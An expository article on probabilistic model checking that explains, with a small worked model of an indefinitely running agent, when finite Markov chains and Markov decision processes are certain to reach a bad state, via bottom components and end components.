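# When a finite Markov model is certain to reach a bad state: bottom components, end components and agents that run indefinitely

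## What does it mean to say that a system will eventually violate a requirement?

Probabilistic model checking is a branch of computer science that calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a requirement. An analyst writes a mathematical model of the system and states the requirement, and an algorithm computes the probability. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives a typical example, the probability that an airbag fails to deploy on demand. Researchers first applied these methods to systems such as wireless protocols and randomised algorithms, and more recently to software agents built around large language models (LLMs).

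Suppose a system must never do a certain thing and has no fixed end date. The probability that it breaks this requirement at some time, however late, can be zero, one or anything between. If the model has finitely many states, an analyst who knows which changes of state are possible, but not how probable they are, can tell whether the probability is zero, one or in between. Finding the exact value when it lies between zero and one takes much more information.

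### States and chains

A state is one possible configuration of the system, and the modeller decides what it includes. A light switch needs two states. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists the state of the task, the agent's memory and the history of its tool calls as parts of an LLM agent's state.

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, one step at a time. Its current state contains all the information that can influence its future (Parker, 2011, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Oxford lecture course). From every state, the probabilities of the possible next steps add up to one. From here on, "Markov chain" means the simplest kind, in which these probabilities never change with time.

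The condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because a modeller can include in the state whatever part of the past still matters, though this adds states. One can also check the condition against data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to recorded runs of LLM agents and tests statistically whether a chain whose next state depends on the last two states would describe the runs better than one whose next state depends only on the last.

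A three-state Markov chain can model an agent that does a job indefinitely. In state W the agent is working normally. In state D it is degraded, perhaps because it has lost part of its instructions. In state V it has done something forbidden. From W the agent stays in W with probability 0.98 and moves to D with probability 0.02. From D it returns to W with probability 0.95 and moves to V with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. V is a bad state, meaning one the system must never enter, and a violation is the first entry into a bad state.

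### From single paths to "eventually"

A path is a sequence of states in which every step has probability above zero. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the system starts in W, the path W, W, D, V has probability 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00098.

A system eventually violates a requirement if it enters a bad state at some time. The agent might fail on the third step or the three-millionth, but every run that fails has exactly one first failure. The probability of eventual violation is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all finite paths that start in W and end at their first arrival in V. There are infinitely many such paths, but the sum is still between zero and one. Parker defines the probability of reaching a set of states this way. The probability that an error never occurs is one minus this sum.

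That sum does not depend on what the system does after it reaches V, so modellers usually make bad states absorbing, which means that the system can never leave them. The RWTH Aachen lecture course *Advanced model checking* does this by deleting every transition out of the target states and adding a loop from each of them to itself. *EigenSafe* (2025), which applies the same idea to robots, treats the first exit from the set of allowed states as a permanent failure and merges all the ways of failing into one unsafe state. The probability that the robot is still safe can then never rise over time.

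A real agent may keep working after it breaks a rule, and somebody may repair it. A model with an absorbing V leaves this out, so an agent that fails once looks the same as one that fails every day. The model is suitable for working out whether a violation ever happens, but not how often violations happen or how bad they are.

### Almost surely

The run in which the agent stays in W forever is a path in the model, because every step of it is possible. The probability that the agent has never left W is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, after 100 steps and about two in a billion after 1,000 steps. This probability tends to zero as the number of steps grows, so the run has probability zero.

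An event happens almost surely when it has probability one, even if some possible runs avoid it. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) gives the example of a program that resends a message over a bad radio link until it gets through. Each attempt fails with probability 0.1. The program delivers the message with probability one, although there is an infinite run in which every attempt fails. Delivery is therefore almost sure, but it does not happen on all paths, which would be a stronger property. *Model checking probabilistic systems* (Randour, 2021) calls the stronger kind of property sure and the weaker kind almost-sure.

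The exceptional runs seem to offer no practical comfort, since nobody will ever observe one. But because these runs exist, "the agent will violate the requirement almost surely" should be read as a statement about probability, and proving it takes more than checking what is possible on each path separately.

Any path from W to V has finitely many steps, each with probability above zero, so the probability of the whole path, which is the product of those probabilities, is also above zero. A violation probability of exactly zero therefore means that no path to a bad state exists.

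### One example, three kinds of answer

Let w and d be the probabilities of eventual violation when the agent starts in W and in D. We can find them without summing an infinite list, because each equals the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, weighted by the chance of stepping to each. From W this gives w = 0.98w + 0.02d, which simplifies to w = d. The two are equal because an agent in W is certain to reach D, and nothing bad can happen before it does. The answer therefore depends on the steps out of D, and changing those alone produces all three kinds of answer.

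The agent as described, which we call the leaky version, goes from D to V with probability 0.05. The probability d of eventually reaching V from D therefore satisfies d = 0.95w + 0.05. Since w = d, this gives 0.05d = 0.05, so d = 1 and the agent violates the requirement almost surely. If the chance of going from D to V were one in a million, d would still be 1, but the expected wait before a violation would be far longer.

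If we now remove the arrow from D to V, a degraded agent always recovers and the probability of reaching V is 0. But the equations become w = d and d = w, which hold for any shared value from 0 to 1. Parker warns of this problem with an even smaller chain. The remedy is to find the states that have no route to the target and set their values to zero before solving the equations. So even calculating the probabilities requires first checking which states can reach which.

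For the parking version, add a state P in which the agent sits switched off for good. From D the agent goes to W with probability 0.5, to P with 0.45 and to V with 0.05. P never leads to V, so it contributes zero, and d = 0.5w + 0.05. The agent always returns from W to D, so w = d, which gives d = 0.1. We can also get this figure by ignoring the half of visits to D that lead back to W, since the agent will be in D again later. The other visits end in P or V, and the share that ends in V is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. If D goes to P with 0.35 and to V with 0.15, the share rises to 0.3.

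| Version | Where D leads | Probability of eventual violation from W |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | W 1 | 0 |
| Leaky | W 0.95, V 0.05 | 1 |
| Parking | W 0.5, P 0.45, V 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Parking, riskier | W 0.5, P 0.35, V 0.15 | 0.3 |

The 0.02 chance of slipping from W into D has no influence on any row, provided that it is above zero.

Fitted models of real agents tend to have absorbing states, which a run never leaves once it enters them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* sorts the steps of recorded runs into clusters, treats the clusters as states, and adds two absorbing states, one for success and one for fatal failure. It assumes that every run ends in one of these two. It also adds one to every transition count before computing probabilities, so that a move missing from the recordings does not get probability zero. This is statistically sensible, but it gives every other state some chance of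 going straight to success and some chance of going straight to failure. The probability of eventual failure is then strictly between zero and one whatever the recordings contain, so the fitted chain can't be used to determine whether failure is impossible or certain.

### The graph without the numbers

Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* defines the transition graph of a Markov chain as the directed graph whose points are the states, with an arrow from one state to another exactly when the probability of that step is above zero. The graph leaves out the probabilities themselves, so a step with probability 0.98 and a step with probability one in a million are represented by the same kind of arrow.

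Such a graph divides into strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of states in which every state can reach every other. In the leaky version, W and D form one component, since the agent can go back and forth between them, and V is a component by itself. The parking versions have P as a further component. The versions also differ in which arrows leave the component containing W and D. In the sealed version no arrow leaves it, which makes it a bottom component. In the leaky version one arrow leaves it, to V. In the parking versions arrows leave it for both V and P.

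### When the agent has a choice

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain by letting an agent, or an adversary, choose one of the available actions in each state. The system then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of a slippery grid, where the action "right" takes the agent to the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes it drift to one side.

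The running example becomes an MDP as follows.

- In W the only action is "work", which leads to W with 0.98 and to D with 0.02.
- In D the agent can "retry", which leads to W with 0.95 and to V with 0.05, or "park", which leads to P for certain.
- In P it can "wait", and stay there, or "resume", and go back to W.
- V is absorbing.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and fixing one turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain. If the agent always retries in D, the result is the leaky version, and the agent violates the requirement almost surely. If it always parks, the probability of a violation is 0, even if it resumes work every time, because it cycles through W, D and P and never reaches V.

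Policies may also choose actions at random or use memory. Suppose the agent retries on its first two visits to D, parks on the third, and then waits forever. It gets past both retries with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the probability of a violation is 0.0975. This policy isn't memoryless, since it treats the same state D differently at different times, but it becomes memoryless if the state includes the number of visits to D. Forejt and colleagues show that the same construction works for any policy with finite memory, and that the result is again a finite Markov chain.

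The policy can be a language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that asks an LLM for its action in every state that the LLM's choices can lead to. The program builds the resulting Markov chain and passes it to Storm, a standard model checker, for an exact answer. The method needs a finite model of the environment and an LLM that chooses each action from the current state alone.

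When a model includes choices, the probability of violation can depend on the policy, so the analyst asks for the smallest or largest probability over all policies. In the example these are 0 and 1. If the choices belong to a controller that the designer can program, the smallest value shows what a good design could achieve. If they represent an unknown environment or a hostile user, the largest value is the one to worry about.

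All this assumes that the policy sees the true state. Baier and colleagues illustrate the importance of this assumption with the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, sees a losing door opened, and may then switch. A policy with access to the full state of the game wins the car every time, since the state includes where the car is. A real contestant, who lacks that information, can win with probability at most two thirds. Similarly, an agent that parks whenever it is degraded has to be able to tell that it is degraded, and it may have lost that ability.

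### Zero, one and in between

A question is qualitative if it asks whether a probability is exactly zero or exactly one, and quantitative if it asks for the value. For a finite Markov chain with fixed probabilities, the transition graph is enough to answer every qualitative question about eventual violation. For a finite MDP, the graph with its arrows labelled by action is enough to determine whether the smallest and largest probabilities of violation over all policies are zero or one. Forejt and colleagues note that qualitative analysis requires only knowing which transitions are possible.

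The arrows alone can show that the answer lies strictly between zero and one, but finding its value requires the probabilities on them. The two parking versions have the same states and arrows, yet their answers are 0.1 and 0.3.

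## Why does the graph alone decide it in a finite Markov chain?

If the leaky agent has any nonzero chance of going from D to V, however small, it will almost surely violate its requirement. This is because the agent runs indefinitely, and in a finite chain an event that stays possible wherever the system goes will almost surely happen. The proof uses the fact that a finite chain almost surely ends up in one of its bottom components.

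### Bottom components

A bottom component is a strongly connected component that no transition leaves. A system that enters one stays there forever and can always get back to any of its states, because they can all reach each other. An absorbing state is a bottom component by itself.

Every state of a finite chain has a route to some bottom component. If a state's component isn't a bottom component, some arrow leads out of it to another component. No route leads back, because that would make the two a single component. A route that keeps leaving components in this way never returns to an earlier one, and since there are only finitely many, it must eventually reach a component with no arrow out, which is a bottom component.

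A finite Markov chain almost surely enters a bottom component and then visits every state of that component infinitely often. This theorem is needed because the existence of a route doesn't by itself mean that the system takes it. Katoen calls the result the long-run theorem. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, call it a fundamental property of Markov chains and cite a 1976 textbook by Kemeny and colleagues.

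### The proof

Suppose the chain has N states, and let p_min be its smallest nonzero transition probability. From any state, a shortest path to a bottom component never repeats a state, so it has fewer than N steps, each with probability at least p_min. The chain therefore enters a bottom component within N steps with probability at least q = p_min^N. This bound may be tiny, but it is positive and the same for every starting state.

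We can cut the run into blocks of N steps. Whatever state the system is in at the start of a block, its chance of getting through the block without entering a bottom component is at most 1 − q. The next state of a Markov chain depends only on the present one, so this bound holds however the system reached that state, and the bounds for successive blocks multiply. The chance of getting through k blocks is therefore at most (1 − q)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. The probability of never entering a bottom component is no larger than any of these bounds, so it is zero.

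LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the same argument for chains in which every state has a route to an absorbing state. Its bound uses the length of the longest of the shortest routes and the largest chance of failing to reach an absorbing state along them. This bound is sharper than p_min^N but requires more information about the chain.

The other half of the theorem is that a system in a bottom component almost surely visits every state of that component infinitely often. Let t be any state in the component. Every state there has a route to t, and the system can't leave, so the block argument applies again with t as the destination, and the system almost surely visits t. It is then still in the component, so by the same argument it almost surely visits t again, and so on. For each number m, the probability of fewer than m visits to t is therefore zero. There are only countably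 many pairs of t and m, so the probability that any state is visited only finitely often is also zero.

The run almost surely contains every finite path of its bottom component infinitely often, a stronger result given in *Verifying ω-Regular Properties of Markov Chains* (Bustan, Rubin and Vardi, 2004). This is because each visit to the path's first state is a fresh chance to follow the whole path. If the path has probability p, the chance of missing it on m separate attempts is at most (1 − p)^m. In the sealed version, an agent in W slips into D ten times in a row, returning to W for only one step each time, with probability 0.02^10, or about one in 10^17. It still almost surely does so infinitely often. If an operator counts ten slips in a row as a failure, even the sealed agent almost surely fails.

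### From the theorem to the criterion

If we make every bad state absorbing, each bad state is a bottom component by itself, and every other bottom component contains only good states, meaning states that are not bad. By the theorem, the system almost surely ends either in a bad state or in a bottom component of good states, where it can never violate the requirement.

The probability of a violation is 0 exactly when no bad state is reachable, since every finite path has positive probability. It is 1 exactly when every reachable bottom component is bad. If a good one is reachable, the path to it has positive probability and the runs that take it are safe forever, so the probability of a violation is less than 1. If none is reachable, the system still almost surely enters a bottom component, which must be bad.

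The condition can also be stated without components. A violation is almost sure exactly when a bad state is reachable from every state that the system can reach before a violation. The two versions are equivalent because a state with no route to a bad state must lead into a good bottom component, and no state in a good bottom component has a route to a bad one. If the starting state is random, the condition must hold for every starting state with positive probability.

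| Version | Bottom components reachable from W, with V absorbing | Probability of eventual violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | {W, D} | 0 |
| Leaky | {V} | 1 |
| Parking | {V}, {P} | strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Parking, with a possible restart from P | {V} | 1 |

In the last row, the agent parks as before, but at each step there is a one-in-a-million chance that a scheduled job restarts it and sends it from P back to W. An arrow now leaves P, so P is no longer a bottom component, and the probability of eventual violation rises from 0.1 to 1. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) give a similar example in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, where one extra transition raises the probability of reaching a state from 0.5 to 1. They point out that the transition could be so improbable that someone watching runs of the system would be very unlikely to see it.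 The criterion is exact for the graph the analyst draws, but a single missing arrow can change the answer completely.

The bad states also need to be absorbing. Suppose operators switch the leaky agent off for good as soon as it does something forbidden, and an analyst draws this as an arrow from V to P. The only bottom component is then {P}, which contains no bad state, so an analyst who looked only at where the chain ends up would call the agent safe, even though it almost surely passes through V before reaching P. Making V absorbing removes the mistake.

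### How fast the chance of survival shrinks

The proof also gives an upper bound on the probability of avoiding bad states for a given number of steps. Suppose there are n good states and a bad state is reachable from each of them. A shortest path from a good state to a bad one visits each good state at most once before its last step, so it has at most n steps. From any good state, the chain therefore reaches a bad state within n steps with probability at least p_min^n, so the probability of surviving kn steps is at most (1 − p_min^n)^k.

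In the leaky version n is 2 and p_min is 0.02, so the bound for 2k steps is 0.9996^k. The actual probabilities give a tighter bound. From W, the chance of reaching V through D in two steps is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and from D the risk is 0.05 on the next step. Every block of two steps therefore has a risk of at least 0.001, so the chance of surviving 2k steps is at most 0.999^k. For 10,000 steps this bound is about 0.0067, compared with about 0.135 using p_min alone. The exact chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.00005.

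So the bounds are loose even in a chain with two good states. With 100 good states and a p_min of 0.01, p_min^n is 10^−200, and the bound is useless for predicting when a violation will occur. The proof only requires that p_min^n be above zero.

A version of the argument also covers chains in which the system may end up safe. *Efficient Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with an Unbounded Counter* (2011) bounds the time until a run either reaches its target or enters a state from which the target can't be reached. In the parking version, this means reaching V or P. The agent does so within two steps with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 from W and 0.5 from D, so the probability that it has reached neither after 2k steps is at most 0.99^k. Every run therefore almost surely reaches V or P, and the transition probabilities determine how likely each is.

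### Why the values matter when both ends are reachable

The agent can take the arrow from D to V at most once, since V is absorbing. The probability of a violation therefore equals the expected number of times the agent takes that arrow, which is the expected number of visits to D multiplied by the chance of going to V on each visit. LibreTexts proves the general rule, using one matrix for the expected visits and another for the chances of stepping from each state into each absorbing state.

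In the leaky version, each visit to D ends the run with probability 0.05, so the agent visits D 20 times on average, and 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the chance of going to V is one in a million, the agent visits D a million times on average, and the product is still 1. Reducing the risk per visit by any factor increases the average number of visits by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

In the parking version the agent has a safe place to stop, so this cancellation fails and a lower risk per visit does lower the risk over all time. Half of all visits to D end in V or P, so the agent makes two visits on average, and the probability of a violation is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. If the designers cut the chance of going to V to 0.005 and gave the difference to P, the agent would still make two visits on average, and the probability of a violation would be 2 × 0.005 = 0.01.

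When a good and a bad bottom component are both reachable, the graph alone determines only that the probability of reaching the bad state is between 0 and 1. That probability is close to 1 if the arrows along some route to the bad state have nearly all the probability, and close to 0 if the arrows along a route to the good component do. Shifting probability gradually from one route to the other, without removing any arrow, gives every value in between.

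This is why Courcoubetis and Yannakakis sort the states before they calculate anything. For the kind of requirement treated here, one group of states satisfies it with probability 1, another with probability 0, and the rest are undecided. They identify all three groups from the graph and solve equations only for the undecided states. They also prove that these equations have just one solution. Suppose there were two. The difference between them at an undecided state is a weighted average of the differences one step later, and the difference is zero at decided states. After k steps, the total weight left on undecided states is the probability that the run is still undecided. As before, this probability tends to zero, so the two solutions must be equal.

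The same reasoning explains why the sealed version's equations held for any shared value of w and d. A sealed agent moves between W and D forever, so unless the analyst has already marked those states as having probability 0, the weight on them never shrinks and two solutions can differ.

### Where the proof uses finiteness and constant probabilities

The number q depends on two properties of a finite chain. Its routes have a maximum length, and its positive transition probabilities have a minimum. An infinite chain may lack either property. Křetínský and Rotar (2018) note in *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* that a run of an infinite chain may enter a bottom component with probability less than 1.

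Katoen's proof of the theorem takes a different route that makes the role of finiteness easier to see. He starts from the set of states that a run visits infinitely often. If a run visits t infinitely often, it almost surely also visits each possible next state of t infinitely often, by the fresh-chances argument above. This also holds in infinite chains. In a finite chain, though, an endless run must visit at least one state infinitely often, so the set is not empty. Almost surely no arrow leads out of the set, and all its states can reach each other, so it is a bottom component. In an infinite chain, a run may visit no state infinitely often, and then the set is empty.

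The proof also assumed that the probabilities stay the same, since the same q has to work for every block. Suppose that engineers patch the leaky agent after each visit to D, so that its chance of going to V is 1/4 on the first visit, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The arrow from D to V never disappears, but the agent's chance of never violating the requirement is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

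In *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in the quantitative temporal logic qTL*, McIver and Morgan (2002) study a program that stops with probability 1/n² when its counter is at n and otherwise adds one to the counter. Started at n, it has only a 1/n probability of ever stopping. They treat the counter as part of the state, which makes the probabilities constant and the number of states infinite. A chain whose probabilities change over time can likewise be rewritten as an infinite chain with constant probabilities, so the assumptions of constant probabilities and finitely many states are closely related.

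The proof needs only a positive lower bound on p_min, however, not constant probabilities. If the patches could never push the chance of going from D to V below one in a billion, that bound would exist, the block argument would work, and the violation would again be almost sure. McIver and Morgan call probabilities "abstract" if they stay a fixed distance away from both 0 and 1, and they prove that in a finite state space, whether an eventual event is almost sure depends only on these abstract probabilities and never on their precise values. The analyst of an agent whose behaviour drifts therefore doesn't have to know the probabilities or assume that they stay constant, but does have to know whether the risk keeps shrinking towards zero or levels off. A finite record of past behaviour can't establish that by itself.

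### Who worked this out

The theorem about bottom components comes from the general theory of Markov chains. Its use for checking programs goes back to *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1982), which appeared in full the next year. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli considered concurrent processes that may make random choices, with a scheduler deciding which process runs next. They modelled each process as a Markov chain over a common set of states, and asked when the processes reach a set of goal states almost surely.

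They required this to hold under every fair schedule, roughly one that never ignores a process forever. Without fairness, a scheduler could often block the goal by never running the one process that leads there. For finite state spaces, they found necessary and sufficient conditions that a machine can check. They remarked that their method depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. Their goal was successful termination, but the mathematics is the same when the goal is a violation. Hart and Sharir (1983), in *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs*, then studied the worst-case probability of termination under a fair schedule and described the programs for which it is exactly 1.

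Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, moved from termination to requirements written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events in time. McIver and Morgan credit Vardi with showing that whether such a requirement holds with probability one doesn't depend on the precise probabilities. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) called this well known. Following Vardi, they modelled a concurrent program as a Markov chain with some extra states in which a scheduler picks the next step, and counted the program as correct only if it meets its requirement with probability one under every scheduler.

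## What changes when the agent can choose its actions?

A Markov chain stays in a bottom component forever because no arrow leads out of it. In an MDP each arrow belongs to an action, and the system can follow it only if the agent takes that action. In the running example the only arrow from a good state to V belongs to "retry", so whether the agent stays among W, D and P forever depends on its policy. To determine what can happen under any policy, we need a version of the bottom component that includes the actions.

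### End components

An end component is a non-empty set of states together with at least one chosen action for each state. The chosen actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. Luca de Alfaro developed the idea in a 1997 doctoral thesis. Forejt and colleagues informally describe end components as the parts of an MDP where a system can remain forever once it has entered them. A maximal end component (MEC) is one whose states and actions are not all contained in another end component.

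The running example has four end components. The first is P with "wait", because an agent that waits stays in P. The second is W, D and P with "work", "park" and "resume", and adding "wait" in P gives the third. The fourth is V with its loop. No end component includes "retry", since a retry may lead to V and nothing leads back from there. W with "work" isn't an end component by itself, because work sometimes leads to D. The MECs are {V} with its loop and {W, D, P} with all four of its safe actions.

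A Markov chain is an MDP with one action in each state, and its end components are exactly its bottom components. When states have more actions, an end component need not be a bottom component. If we draw all the arrows of the example in one graph, {W, D, P} is a strongly connected component, but it isn't a bottom component because an arrow leads out of it. It still contains an end component because the agent can avoid the action that arrow belongs to.

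### What an endless run repeats

Under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often, and the actions it takes infinitely often in them, almost surely form an end component. Křetínský (2021), in *Quantitative Verification*, gives this as the basic fact about end components, and Christel Baier notes in a tutorial on probabilistic model checking that it holds for all schedulers (another word for policies). The theorem about bottom components doesn't directly apply here, because a policy may remember the whole past and never settle into a pattern, in which case the chain it produces has infinitely many states.

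To prove it, fix a policy and consider one endless run. The MDP has finitely many state-action pairs, so some occur infinitely often in the run. Collect the pairs that do. Every state the run visits infinitely often appears in the collection with at least one action, because the agent acts at every visit and has finitely many actions to choose from.

Next we show that no collected action leads out of the collection. Suppose the run takes "work" in W infinitely often. The policy decides whether the agent works again but doesn't affect how the work turns out, so the agent has the same chance of slipping into D each time. As in a Markov chain, it therefore almost surely slips into D infinitely often. The same holds for every action and each of its possible outcomes. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems*, call this a local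 fairness condition.

We still need to show that the collected actions connect all the collected states. Any pair outside the collection occurs only finitely often, so from some step onwards the run uses only collected pairs. After that step it still visits each collected state infinitely often, so it travels from each of them to every other by collected actions. The collection is therefore an end component.

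The end component a run finishes in depends on the policy and on chance, so the theorem doesn't determine it. If the agent always parks and resumes, the run finishes in {W, D, P}. If the agent retries on its first two visits to D, and after that parks and waits forever, the run may finish in {P} or in {V}.

### Overlapping end components merge

Unlike bottom components, two different end components can share a state. In the example, P with "wait" overlaps the end component that uses "work", "park" and "resume". When two end components share a state, their union is also an end component. This is because each chosen action keeps the agent inside the end component it came from, and the agent can get from any state of one to any state of the other through the shared state.

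A state belongs to at most one MEC, because two MECs that shared a state would merge into a larger one. An MDP therefore has no more MECs than states, but it can have exponentially many end components, as Křetínský notes. For example, if a robot in a building with 20 rooms can choose to stay where it is or move to any other room, every non-empty set of rooms gives an end component. There are more than a million end components but only one MEC. Once the bad states have been made absorbing, an analyst who wants to know where an agent could stay forever needs to look only at the MECs.

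### Four questions with answers in the graph

For an MDP, we can ask whether the smallest probability of violation over all policies is 0 or 1, and ask the same about the largest, which gives four qualitative questions. As before, every bad state is absorbing.

| Question | In terms of probability | The answer is yes exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Is every policy safe? | The largest value is 0 | No path from the starting state leads to a bad state, whatever actions the agent takes |
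| Can some policy avoid violation for certain? | The smallest value is 0 | The starting state is in a closed safe set |
| Does every policy violate almost surely? | The smallest value is 1 | No path of good states leads to an end component without bad states |
| Can some policy violate almost surely? | The largest value is 1 | The agent can keep to actions that always leave a route to a bad state open |

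None of these conditions involves a probability. Chatterjee and colleagues remark that, for questions about what a policy can achieve almost surely, an analyst may treat all the possible outcomes of an action as equally likely. Chatterjee and Łącki (2013), in *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth*, argue that such questions are useful in practice because modelling simplifications make it hard to say which probability below 1 would be good enough, and because the answers don't change when the estimated probabilities are slightly off.

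The condition for every policy to be safe holds because, for any finite path, some policy takes the actions along it and so gives that path positive probability.

An agent can avoid violation for certain exactly when it starts in a closed safe set. Such a set contains no bad state, and in each of its states some action leads only to states in the set. An agent that starts in the set can take such an action at every step and never leave. Conversely, if some policy has a violation probability of 0, the states it reaches with positive probability, including the starting state, form a closed safe set. None of them is bad, and in each of them the policy takes some action with positive probability, so it also reaches every possible outcome of that action with positive probability. An agent that stays in the set is safe on every possible run, with no exceptions of probability zero.

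Chatterjee and Łącki give the condition for some policy to violate almost surely in terms of a set of states that includes the target. From every state in the set, the agent can follow a path to the target using only actions that cannot lead outside the set. In the running example, W, D and V form such a set if the agent keeps to "work" and "retry". From W or D, a policy can then take an action that has some chance of bringing the system one step closer to V. Since the system never leaves the set, the block argument from the previous section shows that it almost surely reaches V.

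An attacker who wants the agent to violate the requirement needs a policy that makes progress towards a violation. The maximum violation probability is 1 from W, D and P, because an agent that has parked can resume. Judged only by these probabilities, "park" is as good as "retry" in D, but an agent that always parks never violates the requirement. Křetínský therefore considers only the actions that maximise the probability and, among them, chooses one that minimises the number of steps in which a violation can be reached. Minimising the probability needs no such rule, because an agent that postpones a violation forever has avoided it.

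Allowing policies to use memory or random choices doesn't change any of the four answers. Forejt and colleagues use the fact that some memoryless policy without random choices attains the smallest probability of reaching a target, and another attains the largest. Křetínský adds that this fails when the number of steps is limited, because the best action may depend on how many steps are left.

A model can also have a reachable bad state that no policy reaches almost surely. In an example by Forejt and colleagues, a system can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise starts over, or by a risky one, which succeeds or fails completely with probability 0.5 each. If complete failure is the bad state, the smallest probability of reaching it is 0, because the system can always use the safe procedure. The largest is 0.5, because the first risky attempt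 always ends in either success or complete failure.

### When every policy fails

We call an end component safe if it contains no bad states. Every policy reaches a bad state with probability 1 exactly when no path of good states leads from the starting state to a safe end component.

Suppose first that a path of good states leads to a safe end component. A policy can take the actions along this path and, if it reaches the component, take only the component's chosen actions from then on. With positive probability it follows the whole path, after which it can never reach a bad state, so it has a positive probability of never violating the requirement.

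Now suppose that no such path exists, and take any policy. A run that never violates visits only good states. By the theorem above, the states and actions that it repeats forever almost surely form an end component, which must then be safe. The run would then contain a path of good states to a safe end component, contradicting our assumption. Runs that never violate therefore have probability zero under this policy.

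The restriction to paths of good states makes no difference when bad states are absorbing, since no path leaves them. It matters when the model includes transitions out of bad states, because a safe end component that the agent can reach only through a bad state doesn't help.

### No chance of survival without a safe place

We can state the same condition with closed safe sets, because the states of any safe end component form a closed safe set, and every non-empty closed safe set contains a safe end component. If the agent uses one fixed action for each state of a closed safe set, chosen to keep it inside, its moves form a finite Markov chain on that set. Every finite chain has a bottom component, and the states of that component, with the chosen actions, form an end component without bad states.

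If a finite MDP gives an agent a positive probability of never violating the requirement, it must also contain a state from which the agent can survive with probability 1. Suppose that some policy, from some state, has a one-in-a-million chance of never violating the requirement. By the theorem about endless runs, the surviving runs almost surely end up in safe end components. The model must therefore contain at least one safe end component, and an agent there can survive with probability 1.

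In an infinite model, an agent can have a positive chance of never violating the requirement without ever reaching a state where that chance is 1. One example is the agent from the previous section, whose engineers patch it after every visit to D. Its chance of never violating the requirement starts at 1/2 and rises to (i + 1)/(i + 2) after i visits without a violation. After ten visits it is 11/12, but it never reaches 1.

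In a finite MDP, the problem of surviving forever therefore reduces to reaching a closed safe set. The union of all such sets is also closed and safe, so it is the largest one. The highest possible probability of surviving forever equals the highest probability of reaching this largest set, because an agent that gets there can stay and a run that survives forever almost surely enters it.

Forejt and colleagues also analyse a version of their example in which the safe procedure sometimes fails. It succeeds with probability 0.3, fails with 0.1 and starts over with 0.6, and the system can't recover from a complete failure. The only safe place is the state in which the task is done. The best policy always uses the safe procedure and reaches that state with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Every policy therefore fails with probability at least 0.25. The graph alone shows where the safe place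 is and that the agent can't be sure of reaching it, but calculating the 0.25 requires the probabilities.

### The example with one action removed at a time

Removing an action from the running example can change the answers to the four questions, as the table shows for an agent that starts in W.

| Actions available | Safe end components reachable from W | Smallest probability of violation | Largest probability of violation |
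|---|---|---|---|
| All | {W, D, P} and {P} | 0 | 1 |
| All except "resume" | {P} | 0 | 1 |
| All except "park" | None | 1 | 1 |
| All except "retry" | {W, D, P} and {P} | 0 | 0 |

With all the actions, {W, D, P} is a safe MEC, so the agent can work indefinitely without a violation. If it always parks in D and resumes at once, it spends on average 50 steps in W, then one in D and one in P, so it is in W about 96% of the time. The largest probability of a violation is still 1, because the agent could always retry. Even an agent that only sometimes retries violates the requirement almost surely if it keeps returning to D and its chance of retrying there never falls below some fixed positive value. To stay in the MEC, the agent must eventually stop retrying.

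Without "resume", the smallest probability of violation is still 0, but P is the only safe place where the agent can stay forever. W, D and P together are still a closed safe set, because "work", "park" and "wait" never lead out of it. But they no longer form an end component, because an agent in P can't get back to W. An agent that takes no risks works until it first slips into D, after about 50 steps on average, and then parks for good. It can work longer only by retrying, and an agent that retries up to ten times before it parks has a 40% chance of a violation. So a certificate showing only that the agent can avoid violation for certain might describe an agent that soon stops working for good.

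Without "park", the agent can only retry in D, and violation is almost sure under every policy. P with "wait" is still a safe end component, but an agent that starts in W cannot reach it. This is the leaky version again, and better judgement cannot help the agent, because it has no decision left to make. The designer has to change the model, for example by restoring "park".

Without "retry" no arrow leads to V, and every policy is safe, including a random one.

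### Whose choices are they?

The mathematics is the same whether the choices belong to a designer who wants to avoid V or to an attacker who wants to reach it, but we ask different questions. Křetínský distinguishes controllable choice, where we ask whether some policy guarantees the desired behaviour, from uncontrollable choice, where we ask whether all policies do.

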